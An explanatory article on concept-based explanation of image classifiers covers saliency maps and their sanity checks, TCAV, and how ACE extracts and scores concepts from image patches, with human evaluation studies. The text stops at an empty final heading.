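# Concept-based explanation of neural networks with ACE, ConceptSHAP and ECLAD

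## What is a concept-based explanation?

A concept-based explanation describes a trained neural network in terms of patterns that people can recognise, and scores each pattern by how much it matters to the network's predictions. For an image classifier, the patterns might be stripes, wheels or scratches. Concept-based explanation is part of explainable AI, a field that develops ways of understanding models whose rules are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. An image classifier contains millions of learned weights, and an engineer who reads them can learn almost nothing about why the network labelled one photograph "police van" and another "ambulance".

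*ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) describes a network that sorts photographs of cast metal parts into good and defective ones. The manufacturer wants the sorting to depend on pinholes, scratches and deformed edges. Suppose a part has a slightly dark edge and an odd shiny patch, and the network rejects it because of the patch. An inspector who knows only the verdict will probably blame the edge, and the fault in the network will go uncorrected. A list of the patterns the network distinguishes, with a score for each, would be more likely to expose that fault.

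ACE, ECLAD and the 2020 method introduced alongside ConceptSHAP can all produce such a list without labelled examples of the patterns. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues presented ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). All three methods followed TCAV, which scores concepts that a person has picked. TCAV was a response to saliency maps, which score pixels.

### From an image to class scores

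ACE, ConceptSHAP and ECLAD explain convolutional neural networks that classify images. Such a network receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes it through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. A filter outputs a large number wherever the input under it matches a certain local pattern, such as an edge at some angle, and its outputs form a new grid. The grids from all the filters are stacked to form the activation map of layer $l$, which has $H_l$ rows, $W_l$ columns and $C_l$ channels, so each position holds a vector of $C_l$ numbers. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the grid, so later activation maps are coarser, but each position in them depends on a larger part of the photograph.

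*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a typical early convolutional network. It has five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others, followed by fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The last layer outputs a score for each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet challenge, whose 1.2 million labelled photographs were the training data.

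How activation maps turn into class scores is easiest to see in a slightly different design, one that ends with global average pooling. As Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues set out in *Grad-CAM* (2016), such a network averages each channel over all positions and then adds up the averages, with a separate set of weights for each class:

$$S_k = \sum_j w_{kj} \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p A_j(p)$$

Here $A_j(p)$ is the value of channel $j$ at position $p$, $Z$ is the number of positions, and $w_{kj}$ is the learned weight of channel $j$ for class $k$. A channel that responds to wheels might have a large positive weight for "police van" and a negative one for "zebra". The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Explanation methods tend to use the raw score, or logit. Simonyan and colleagues preferred it because the probability of a class can also rise when the other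 classes' scores fall.

Each layer needs nothing but the output of the layers before it. One can therefore cut the network at a chosen layer $l$ and write it as two functions, one after the other:

$$f(x) = h_l(f_l(x))$$

The encoder $f_l$ turns the image into activations, and the head $h_l$ turns the activations into class scores. The cut involves no approximation, since the two halves together are the original network. The head has no other access to the image, so whatever affects the prediction, whether a wheel, a shiny patch or the colour of the sky, has to pass through the activations at the cut. This makes the activations a sensible place to look for the patterns behind the predictions. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes ACE and two of its successors using the same split, though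 the notation varies between papers.

The activations at the cut are vectors in the layer's latent space. TCAV flattens a whole activation map into one vector, so a map with 14 × 14 positions and 256 channels becomes a point in a space of 50,176 dimensions. Concept methods assume that images that share a pattern lie close together in this space, or at least in the same direction.

### Saliency maps, local and global explanations

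The older way of explaining an image classifier leaves the middle of the network alone and scores the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear model, $S_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, in which the size of each weight gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is far from linear. Near a given image $x_0$, however, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels:

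$$w = \left. \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right|_{x_0}$$

The saliency map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image has three colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, an operation also used in training, and requires no annotation beyond the class labels.

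Grad-CAM, a widely used related method, averages the gradient of the class score over each channel of the last convolutional layer, sums the channels weighted by those averages, and sets negative values to zero. The resulting heat map is coarse, 14 × 14 for some common networks, and marks the regions that raise the class score.

A saliency map is a local explanation, meaning it explains one prediction on one image. A global explanation covers a whole class or the whole model. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), who introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the example of two cat pictures whose saliency maps mark the ears with different brightness. To judge how much ears matter to the class "cat", someone would have to go through the maps one picture at a time and form an impression. The maps also mark a place without identifying what is there. A bright patch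 over an ear could be due to the pointed outline, the fur, or the contrast with the background. Fel and colleagues describe this as the gap between "where" and "what". This gap would remain even if every map were accurate, and several experiments have given reason to doubt their accuracy.

Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, distinguish three levels of explanation instead of two: the single image, the class and the whole network. In one of their examples, a network may label a Samoyed, a white dog, as a wolf because of the snow behind it. A local explanation can point to the snow in that image, but a class-level explanation is needed to establish whether snow counts towards "wolf" in general.

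Explanations also differ in whether they are built into the network or produced after it has been trained. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) covers built-in designs such as the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of human-defined concepts and then predicts the class from them, so the explanation is part of the calculation. Kim and colleagues point out that anyone who already has an accurate network would have to replace it to use such a design. A post-hoc explanation avoids retraining because it takes the finished network as it is, but it is not guaranteed to match what the network computes. TCAV, ACE, ConceptSHAP and ECLAD are all post-hoc and primarily global.

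### What counts as a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues admit that a precise definition of a concept is hard to give. They offer three requirements instead:

- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people attach similar meanings to it. A single pixel fails this, while a patch of image with a tyre in it passes.
- Coherency: examples of the concept look like one another and unlike the examples of other concepts.
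- Importance: the concept has to be present for the network to classify images of the class correctly.

They do not claim that the list is complete. Meaningfulness and coherency concern human perception, which researchers can test with a questionnaire, while importance concerns the network. A network could depend heavily on a pattern that nobody can recognise or name. This definition would exclude that pattern, even though an engineer would want to know about it.

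Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate importance by saying that the object in an image is necessary for the prediction and the background colour is not. This is true of a network that works as its makers hope, but the snow may well be important to the wolf classifier, and finding that out is a large part of the explanation's purpose.

An algorithm needs a more precise definition than the three requirements, and the literature has settled on vectors. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) loosely defines a concept as a vector that represents the activations of the inputs relevant to it. Posada-Moreno and colleagues add an importance score and a set of example images or patches. An algorithm can use the vector to decide whether a new image contains the concept, and a person can look at the examples to find out what the concept is. The vector may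 be the direction that separates two sets of images, as in TCAV, or the centre of a cluster, as in ECLAD.

Concept extraction is the automatic search for such vectors in a trained network, without labelled examples. Posada-Moreno and colleagues break it into three steps, and *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023), a follow-up that makes ECLAD's scoring cheaper, keeps the same division:

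1. Choose a representation, which means deciding which activations stand for which piece of an image (the whole picture, a patch, a pixel).
2. Find patterns among the representations, for example by clustering them.
3. Score each pattern for its importance to the predictions.

The choice of representation constrains the other steps. For example, if a method assigns one vector to a whole patch, its output cannot show which pixels inside the patch carry the concept. Fel and colleagues count only two steps, extraction and importance scoring, but the difference matters little.

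### TCAV step by step

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) scores concepts that a person supplies. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. She collects photographs of striped things, which need not be zebras, and a second set of random photographs. The sets can be small. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the encoder and records the activations at layer $l$.

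She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activation vectors. Training yields a vector $v$ and a number $b$ such that, for activations $a$, the quantity $a \cdot v + b$ is positive for most striped examples and negative for most random ones. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the usual accuracy at 80 to 95 per cent. The points where the quantity equals zero form a flat boundary through the latent space, and $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side. Scaled to length one, $v$ is the concept activation vector, or CAV, for "striped" at layer $l$.

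The classifier's accuracy is already informative, because it indicates whether the layer encodes the concept at all. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people got better in the higher layers. But a network can encode stripes without using them to recognise zebras, so the analyst needs a further measurement. For each zebra image $x$ she computes how the zebra score would respond if the activations moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along the CAV:

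$$D(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

where $h_{l,k}$ is the head's score for class $k$. This is a directional derivative. A saliency map has one derivative for every pixel, whereas here there is one number for the whole image. In a toy latent space with two dimensions, let the gradient of the zebra score be $(2, -1)$ and the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$. The derivative is $2 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so a step of length 0.01 in the striped direction raises the zebra score by about 0.004.

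The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which this derivative is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : D(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

with $X_k$ the set of images of class $k$. If the derivative is positive for 40 of 50 zebra images, the score is 0.8. The size of the derivatives plays no part. Say that the 40 positive ones are all 5 and the 10 negative ones all −0.1. The average is then about 4, and moving towards stripes clearly helps. Now let the 40 positive ones be 0.001 and the 10 negative ones −5. The average drops to about −1, so that on balance the stripes work against the class, and the TCAV score is still 0.8. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account. They chose the fraction because it is easy to read: near 1 the concept pushes almost every image towards the class, near 0 almost none, and near 0.5 there is no consistent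 effect.

A high score alone proves little, because any two sets of images yield a vector, even two random sets. Swapping two random sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1 (leaving aside derivatives of exactly zero), so the average over many random draws is 0.5. A single draw can still give a score far from 0.5, especially when the gradients for the class's images all point in roughly the same direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues, like Yeh and colleagues, describe the test as a comparison with the scores of random concepts. For zebras, the test rejected the concept "dotted", which had scored high in one layer. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

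### How far to trust the score

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate how much it relied on the picture itself. For cabs, this accuracy and the TCAV score of the picture concept were high in every network. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that the score tracks what a network uses, at least when there are two candidate concepts and the experimenters know both in advance.

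Another test of TCAV used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. This score was for a named medical sign, whereas a heat map would only have highlighted parts of the retina. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

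The TCAV score can vary with the choice of random photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same network and concept may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that the variance of the CAV shrinks roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. The variance of the TCAV score need not shrink, because a derivative counts toward the score only if it is above zero. Suppose 10 of the 40 positive derivatives in the example of the 50 zebras are barely above zero. A slight change in the CAV can turn them negative and lower the score from 0.8 to 0.6, even though the network and the concept are the same.

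In Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis, averaging the score over $s$ separate runs reduces its variance in proportion to $1/s$. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that splitting a fixed supply of images over many runs makes each CAV noisier. They train one CAV on all the images and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that a derivative near zero counts as about one half. Under their statistical assumptions, this function can be set so that the new score has the same mean as the averaged score and no more variance.

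A CAV can represent something other than its label, and using more images does not fix this. Nicolson and colleagues show that the vector for "striped" may also encode "red" if the two are associated in the network's representation, so the score mixes the influence of both. CAVs for the same concept at different layers may also affect the output differently. A CAV can also depend on position, because flattening the activation map gives stripes on the left of the image different coordinates from stripes on the right. Examples with stripes only on the left can therefore produce a vector for "stripes on the left".

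### Why a person has to choose the concepts

TCAV can only score concepts that someone has already thought of. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the space of possible concepts is unlimited, and that people may pick the wrong ones. For example, an analyst won't collect pictures of shiny patches unless she already suspects that the castings network relies on them. Yeh and colleagues add that people may find several concepts that are each mildly related to the prediction but miss the one that matters most. Each concept also needs its own set of labelled examples, which means a lot of labelling for a network with 1,000 classes.

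Kim and colleagues listed automatic identification of concepts as a direction for future work. Automatic extraction reverses the order of the steps. An algorithm first groups the activations of ordinary images that have no concept labels, and a person then looks at the examples in each group and decides what, if anything, to call it.

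## What do saliency maps fail to show?

Critics of saliency maps have two separate complaints. The first is that even an accurate map marks a place in one image without identifying what the network detected there. The second is that some maps reflect the network badly or not at all. A method that finds concepts could fix the first problem and still have the second.

### "Where" without "what"

Suppose that the saliency map for a rejected metal casting is bright along one edge. The network may have responded to a deformation, which is a good reason to reject the part, or to an odd shine, which might come from the factory's lighting. Both would appear in the same pixels, so the map would look the same, but the manufacturer should retrain the network only in the second case. Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe this limitation in terms of groups of pixels. A map can show that the pixels in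 a scratched region matter, but not that they belong together as a scratch, or whether the network distinguishes them from the pixels of an edge.

Collecting more saliency maps helps only a little, because defects appear in different places on different castings. Averaging 500 maps pixel by pixel would mostly produce a blur, so someone would still have to inspect them one by one. Kim and colleagues also warn that local explanations, such as these maps, can contradict each other for two images from the same class.

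Kim and colleagues also tested whether people can draw the right conclusion from saliency maps. They reused the captioned pictures from their test of TCAV and two of the networks, one trained with only correct captions and the other with only random words. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each judged one network. The maps came from two methods. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. For each method and each of the three classes, a worker looked at four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

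Workers shown the maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led them to the right answer, the other kind did not, so two analysts studying the same network could have reached different conclusions because they used different software. For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture, but workers who saw maps from the network with correct captions rated the caption as more important.

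The result is worse for saliency maps than it may seem, because the question was only about location. The caption and the picture occupy different parts of the image, so an accurate and readable map should have been enough to answer it. However, the experiment can't distinguish inaccurate maps from maps that people misread, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether the workers would do better with TCAV scores. It also covered only two networks and two kinds of map.

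### Shifting the input

Part of the trouble is that "saliency map" covers many calculations. The plain gradient has a known weakness, called saturation. If a wheel has already pushed the score for "cab" as high as it can go, a slightly stronger wheel changes nothing and the gradient is close to zero, although removing the wheel would ruin the prediction. One common response is to multiply the gradient by the pixel values (gradient × input). Integrated Gradients goes further and uses a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often a black one:

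$$(x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_k(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x} \, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The gradients along the path include those from before the score levelled off.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that these corrections bring a problem of their own. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that cancels the change. If a first-layer unit computes $w \cdot x + b$, and $m$ is the shift added to the image, the new unit has the bias $b - w \cdot m$, so that

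$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

From there on the two networks are identical, and they give the same prediction for every digit, so the explanation of each prediction should also be the same. The plain gradient passes this test. Gradient × input fails. If the gradient at a black pixel is 2, the pixel's score is 2 × 0 = 0 in the first network and 2 × (−1) = −2 in the second. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, also fails. Integrated Gradients passes if the baseline is the darkest image in each encoding, but fails if it is all zeros.

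Kindermans and colleagues then calculated a shift that would make the gradient × input map of a digit look like a hand-drawn cat. The cat also appeared in the maps from LRP and from Integrated Gradients with either baseline, while the prediction stayed the same. Someone who controls the preprocessing could therefore plant a false explanation. The attack is rather contrived, and it works on Integrated Gradients because the baseline isn't shifted with the image. Shifting both leaves $x - \bar{x}$ and the gradients along the path unchanged, which restores the original map. But a user has to know about the shift to correct for it.

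### Randomising the network

The input shift changes the data and leaves the predictions alone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did the reverse and destroyed what the network had learned, to see whether the maps would change. They ran two tests:

- In the parameter test, they replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until nothing learned remained. They also randomised single layers separately. The networks included Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and small networks for digits and clothing.
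- In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can do no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each unit on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive maps. In the parameter test, these maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

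Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Randomising just the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the class, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps dropped to about zero. With the signs removed, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of the bird in one test image was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. This happens because both methods multiply by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image.

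| Method | Input shift (2017) | Randomisation (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Not tested | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Passed | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Not tested | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Failed | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Depended on the baseline | Mixed |

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model. They use a toy network to show why a map might resemble an edge detector's output. The network slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative outputs to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nearby outputs are above zero. This pattern stays the same within a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even if the filter is random. A person who sees the outline of a bird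 in a map for "bird" will probably find the map convincing, even though the outline may not depend on training.

### What do the randomisation tests prove?

The first reply, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), responded to a workshop version of the work, before the full paper appeared. It defended Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and Taly had helped to invent. The workshop paper had ignored the signs of the scores and had included the black background, which fills nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image and always scores zero with a black baseline. Two maps that share so many zeros will correlate strongly whatever the networks do. Without the background, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the same as when one digit is multiplied by two sets of random numbers. With the signs kept, it fell to zero. Adebayo and colleagues included signed results in the full paper, which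 is why its verdict was mixed. Sundararajan and Taly agree that a viewer might still miss the difference, and they don't claim to have shown that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. If a picture contains a single centred object, a good map for the trained network will highlight the object, and a map for a random network may well do the same, so we learn little about the method from their similarity. They built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. I think this refutes the general claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent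 of the model. It helps less with ordinary photographs, where a map that reflects training looks the same as one that merely traces the object.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, blurred the regions that each saliency map scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP (a method some of them had invented) did clearly better on this test than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their ranking under randomisation. The paper gives two reasons for this conflict.

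One is that noise helps a method pass. A common measure of how similar two maps $A$ and $B$ are, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

with $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance of the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ their variances, and $C_2$ a constant. If the maps are pure noise, the covariance is around zero and so is the similarity, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so they have an unearned advantage.

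The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have changed little. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right to me, though the point about intact layers can't explain why Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same maps when no trained layer was left. They acknowledge that the blurring test is also flawed, because it feeds the network images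 unlike any it was trained on.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) shows that a method can also be designed to pass. The method computes gradient × input for every class and keeps a pixel only if the predicted class gives it the highest positive score or the lowest negative one. In a random network with $k$ classes, each class is equally likely to give a pixel that score, so the pixel survives with probability $1/k$. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the map becomes almost blank. In a trained network, many more pixels get that score from the predicted class, and the map remains readable. Passing in this way shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that the surviving pixels correctly explain the prediction.

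Researchers still use the parameter test, but with more caution about what it measures. In a test on one network and 40 images, *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease recognition, found that the correlation between Grad-CAM maps fell to 0.39 once the final classifier was randomised. For SmoothGrad it was still 0.75, and it fell below 0.4 only after earlier layers were randomised too. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the result depended heavily on the choice of measure. After randomisation, one type of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which looks like a clear failure, but the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 11 per cent, about what chance would give. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the structural similarity index because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. A 2026 review, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treats the tests as necessary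 but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be of no use for the task.

### Which faults could concepts fix?

Concept extraction could, in principle, fix the first complaint. The manufacturer would see a group of patches from many castings instead of one bright edge. If the group contained shiny edges of every shape, the network would probably be responding to the shine. But if every deformed edge in the collection also shines, the patches will be as ambiguous as the map was. Concept extraction would also replace the pile of maps with a score for the whole class.

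The second complaint applies in part to concept-based methods. TCAV, whose scores ACE also uses, takes the plain gradient at a hidden layer, so it avoids the faults of Guided Backpropagation and of multiplying by the input. It also passes the input-shift test if the analyst shifts the concept images too, because the two networks of Kindermans and colleagues have the same activations from the first layer on and so produce the same CAVs and scores. But saturation affects TCAV as it does saliency maps. If more "wheel" can't raise the score for "cab", the derivative along the wheel direction is about zero, and TCAV may miss a concept that the prediction depends on. ECLAD also builds its importance scores from gradients, so it has the same problem. ConceptSHAP does not, because it scores concepts by their contribution to recovered accuracy.

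The randomisation tests also raise a doubt about grouping activations. Adebayo and colleagues note that even untrained convolutional networks represent images in a non-trivial way. Patches of wheels look alike, so their activations may be close together whether or not the network has learned anything about wheels. A tidy group of wheels could then persuade an engineer for the same reason that the outline of a bird does. Repeating the extraction on a randomised copy of the network would show how much of the tidiness comes from the images alone.

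## How does ACE find concepts in image patches?

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) takes a trained classifier and a set of images from one class. It cuts the images into patches, groups the patches that the network represents similarly, and gives each group a TCAV score. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to Inception-V3 and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. One was "police van", a useful example because most people can guess which patterns should matter.

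### Cutting the photographs into segments

ACE starts with 50 random training images of a class, such as police vans. It divides each image into superpixels, which are small connected regions of similar pixels, using an algorithm called SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering). A person or a neural network trained to outline objects could also cut out the wheels, windows and badges, but Ghorbani and colleagues wanted a faster method that works at several levels of detail.

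SLIC first places a chosen number of centres on a regular grid, $S$ pixels apart. It then assigns each pixel to the centre for which this distance is smallest:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + m^2 \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour between the pixel and the centre, and $d_s$ is the distance between them in the image. A large value of the setting $m$ produces compact, squarish regions, while a small value lets the regions follow the edges between colours. Each centre then moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the two steps repeat, usually about ten times. SLIC is fast because it compares each pixel only with nearby centres. At the end, it joins stray fragments to a neighbouring region.

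ACE runs SLIC three times on each photograph, to produce about 15, 50 and 80 segments. In a picture of 300 × 300 pixels, the segment centres would start about 77, 42 and 34 pixels apart. One of the 15 large segments might contain the whole front of a van, and one of the 80 small ones a piece of tyre or a patch of asphalt. The different segment sizes let ACE pick up textures, parts of objects and whole objects. The three runs give about 145 segments per photograph, or about 7,250 for the class.

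SLIC uses only colour and position, so it may separate the dark letters of "POLICE" from a van's white door, or merge the van's white roof with a pale sky. Ghorbani and colleagues accept that some segments will be meaningless or contain several things, and rely on the later steps to remove them.

### Grouping the segments

To compare the segments, ACE passes each one through the network as a separate image. Inception-V3 accepts only images of a fixed size, so ACE crops each segment to a rectangle, fills the area around it with grey (value 117.5, which Inception-V3 treats as zero), and stretches the result to the input size. This can distort the segment's proportions. For example, a tall, narrow strip of a van's door is widened to fill a square.

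ACE then turns each segment into a vector by recording its activations at "mixed_8", a layer near the end of the network. Earlier research had found that the Euclidean distance between such vectors is a good guide to how similar two images look to people. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and judged "mixed_8" the best compromise, because earlier layers were better for matching textures and colours and later ones for matching objects.

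The vectors go into a clustering algorithm called k-means. It assigns each vector to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until little changes. It thereby looks for a small value of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{25} \sum_{a \in G_j} \lVert a - c_j \rVert^2$$

where $G_j$ is the $j$-th group of vectors and $c_j$ its centre. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two algorithms that do not need the number of clusters in advance. One of them, affinity propagation, typically produced between 30 and 70 clusters, which then required a second round of clustering to simplify. They got their best results from k-means.

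K-means assigns every segment to a cluster, even segments that resemble no others, so ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre. Clusters average 290 segments, so this removes at least 86 per cent of all segments. Because the limit is a fixed number rather than a distance, ACE discards many good tyre segments from a tight cluster of tyres, but keeps 40 segments from a loose cluster even if they have little in common.

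The next step removes clusters that come from only a few photographs. With 50 photographs, a cluster survives if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- Its segments come from more than 25 photographs.
- They come from at least 13 photographs, and there are more than 50 of them.
- There are more than 100 of them.

Trimmed clusters have at most 40 segments, so the last two conditions make sense only if they refer to cluster size before trimming. If they do, the rules are lenient, because an average cluster is almost three times as large as the last condition requires. A later run of ACE on a different network is consistent with this. Huang and colleagues asked for 10 clusters per class and obtained 1,211 concepts from 143 classes, or about 8.5 per class.

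Ghorbani and colleagues use the example of police vans to explain the purpose of the rules. Nearly every photograph shows asphalt, so the asphalt segments should form a cluster that ACE keeps. If a single van is parked on grass, its grass segments may also form a cluster because they look alike. ACE should remove that cluster, since grass has nothing to do with police vans in general.

### Which clusters matter?

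Some of the common patterns ACE has found may not affect the prediction, so ACE tests each one. It treats the segments in each cluster as examples of a concept, trains a CAV on them, and computes the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images that the concept pushes towards the class. The random images for comparison come from the same dataset. The instructions for the released code, *ACE* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019), recommend more than 20 random sets, and the sample command uses 40. Both are far fewer than the 500 repetitions typical of the original TCAV experiments, presumably because ACE must score up to 25 concepts for every class.

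For police vans, the tyres and the police logo were among the four most important concepts. Asphalt formed a recognisable cluster but was unimportant. This is roughly what the network's makers would hope for. It also shows why ACE needs the last step. Asphalt is in almost every picture, so ranking concepts by frequency would have put it near the top.

For the class "basketball", ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then looked through 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. A network that learns from such images has little reason to ignore jerseys. An analyst choosing concepts by hand might never have thought of clothing. A useful follow-up would be to test the network on images of a ball on an empty court. In other classes, ACE ranked the parts of a complex object. For example, it ranked the lights of a carousel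 as more important than the seats.

ACE examines one class at a time, so the list of concepts for police vans can't explain on its own why the network mistakes a particular van for something else. Huang and colleagues investigated such a mistake by comparing the lists for two classes. Their network, GoogleNet, had labelled a photograph of a police van as an ambulance. When they measured each concept's influence on the classification of that image, the ambulance concepts scored slightly higher than the police-van concepts.

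### Do people recognise the concepts?

Ghorbani and colleagues ran two experiments with 30 participants each. The first tested coherency, the requirement that examples of a concept look alike. In each question, participants saw six images and picked the one that did not belong. After four practice questions, they answered 15 questions with ACE's concepts and 15 with concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. They got 99 per cent of the ACE questions and 97 per cent of the hand-labelled ones right. Guessing would give about 17 per cent.

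These scores are too close to the maximum to rank the two kinds of concept. They show that the clusters in the test looked coherent, but participants judged only the appearance of the patches, not whether the network uses them.

The second experiment tested meaningfulness. Participants saw four segments of the same concept and four random segments from images of the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four tyres may seem more meaningful than four unrelated segments simply because they match, so the experiment may have measured coherency a second time.

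Participants also described the chosen set in one word, which is a better test of meaning. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77 per cent of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". They had evidently seen the same thing, but the patches alone do not show which word is right, and if the concept was faces, "person" would misdescribe what the network detects.

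In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people an image with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, and asked which concept the region belonged to. The study covered ten classes. With ACE's concepts, participants were right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and they considered only 46 per cent of the concepts recognisable.

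The gap between 99 and 43 per cent is large, but the tasks differ. Spotting an odd patch requires only that the other five look alike. Participants in the later study had to tell a class's concepts apart, so a method that returns two similar clusters of van doors would do badly even if each cluster was coherent. Grobrügge and colleagues were also comparing ACE with their own method. Still, the later task is closer to what a user does when reading a list of police-van concepts, because the list is of little use if its entries are hard to tell apart.

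### Does the network depend on them?

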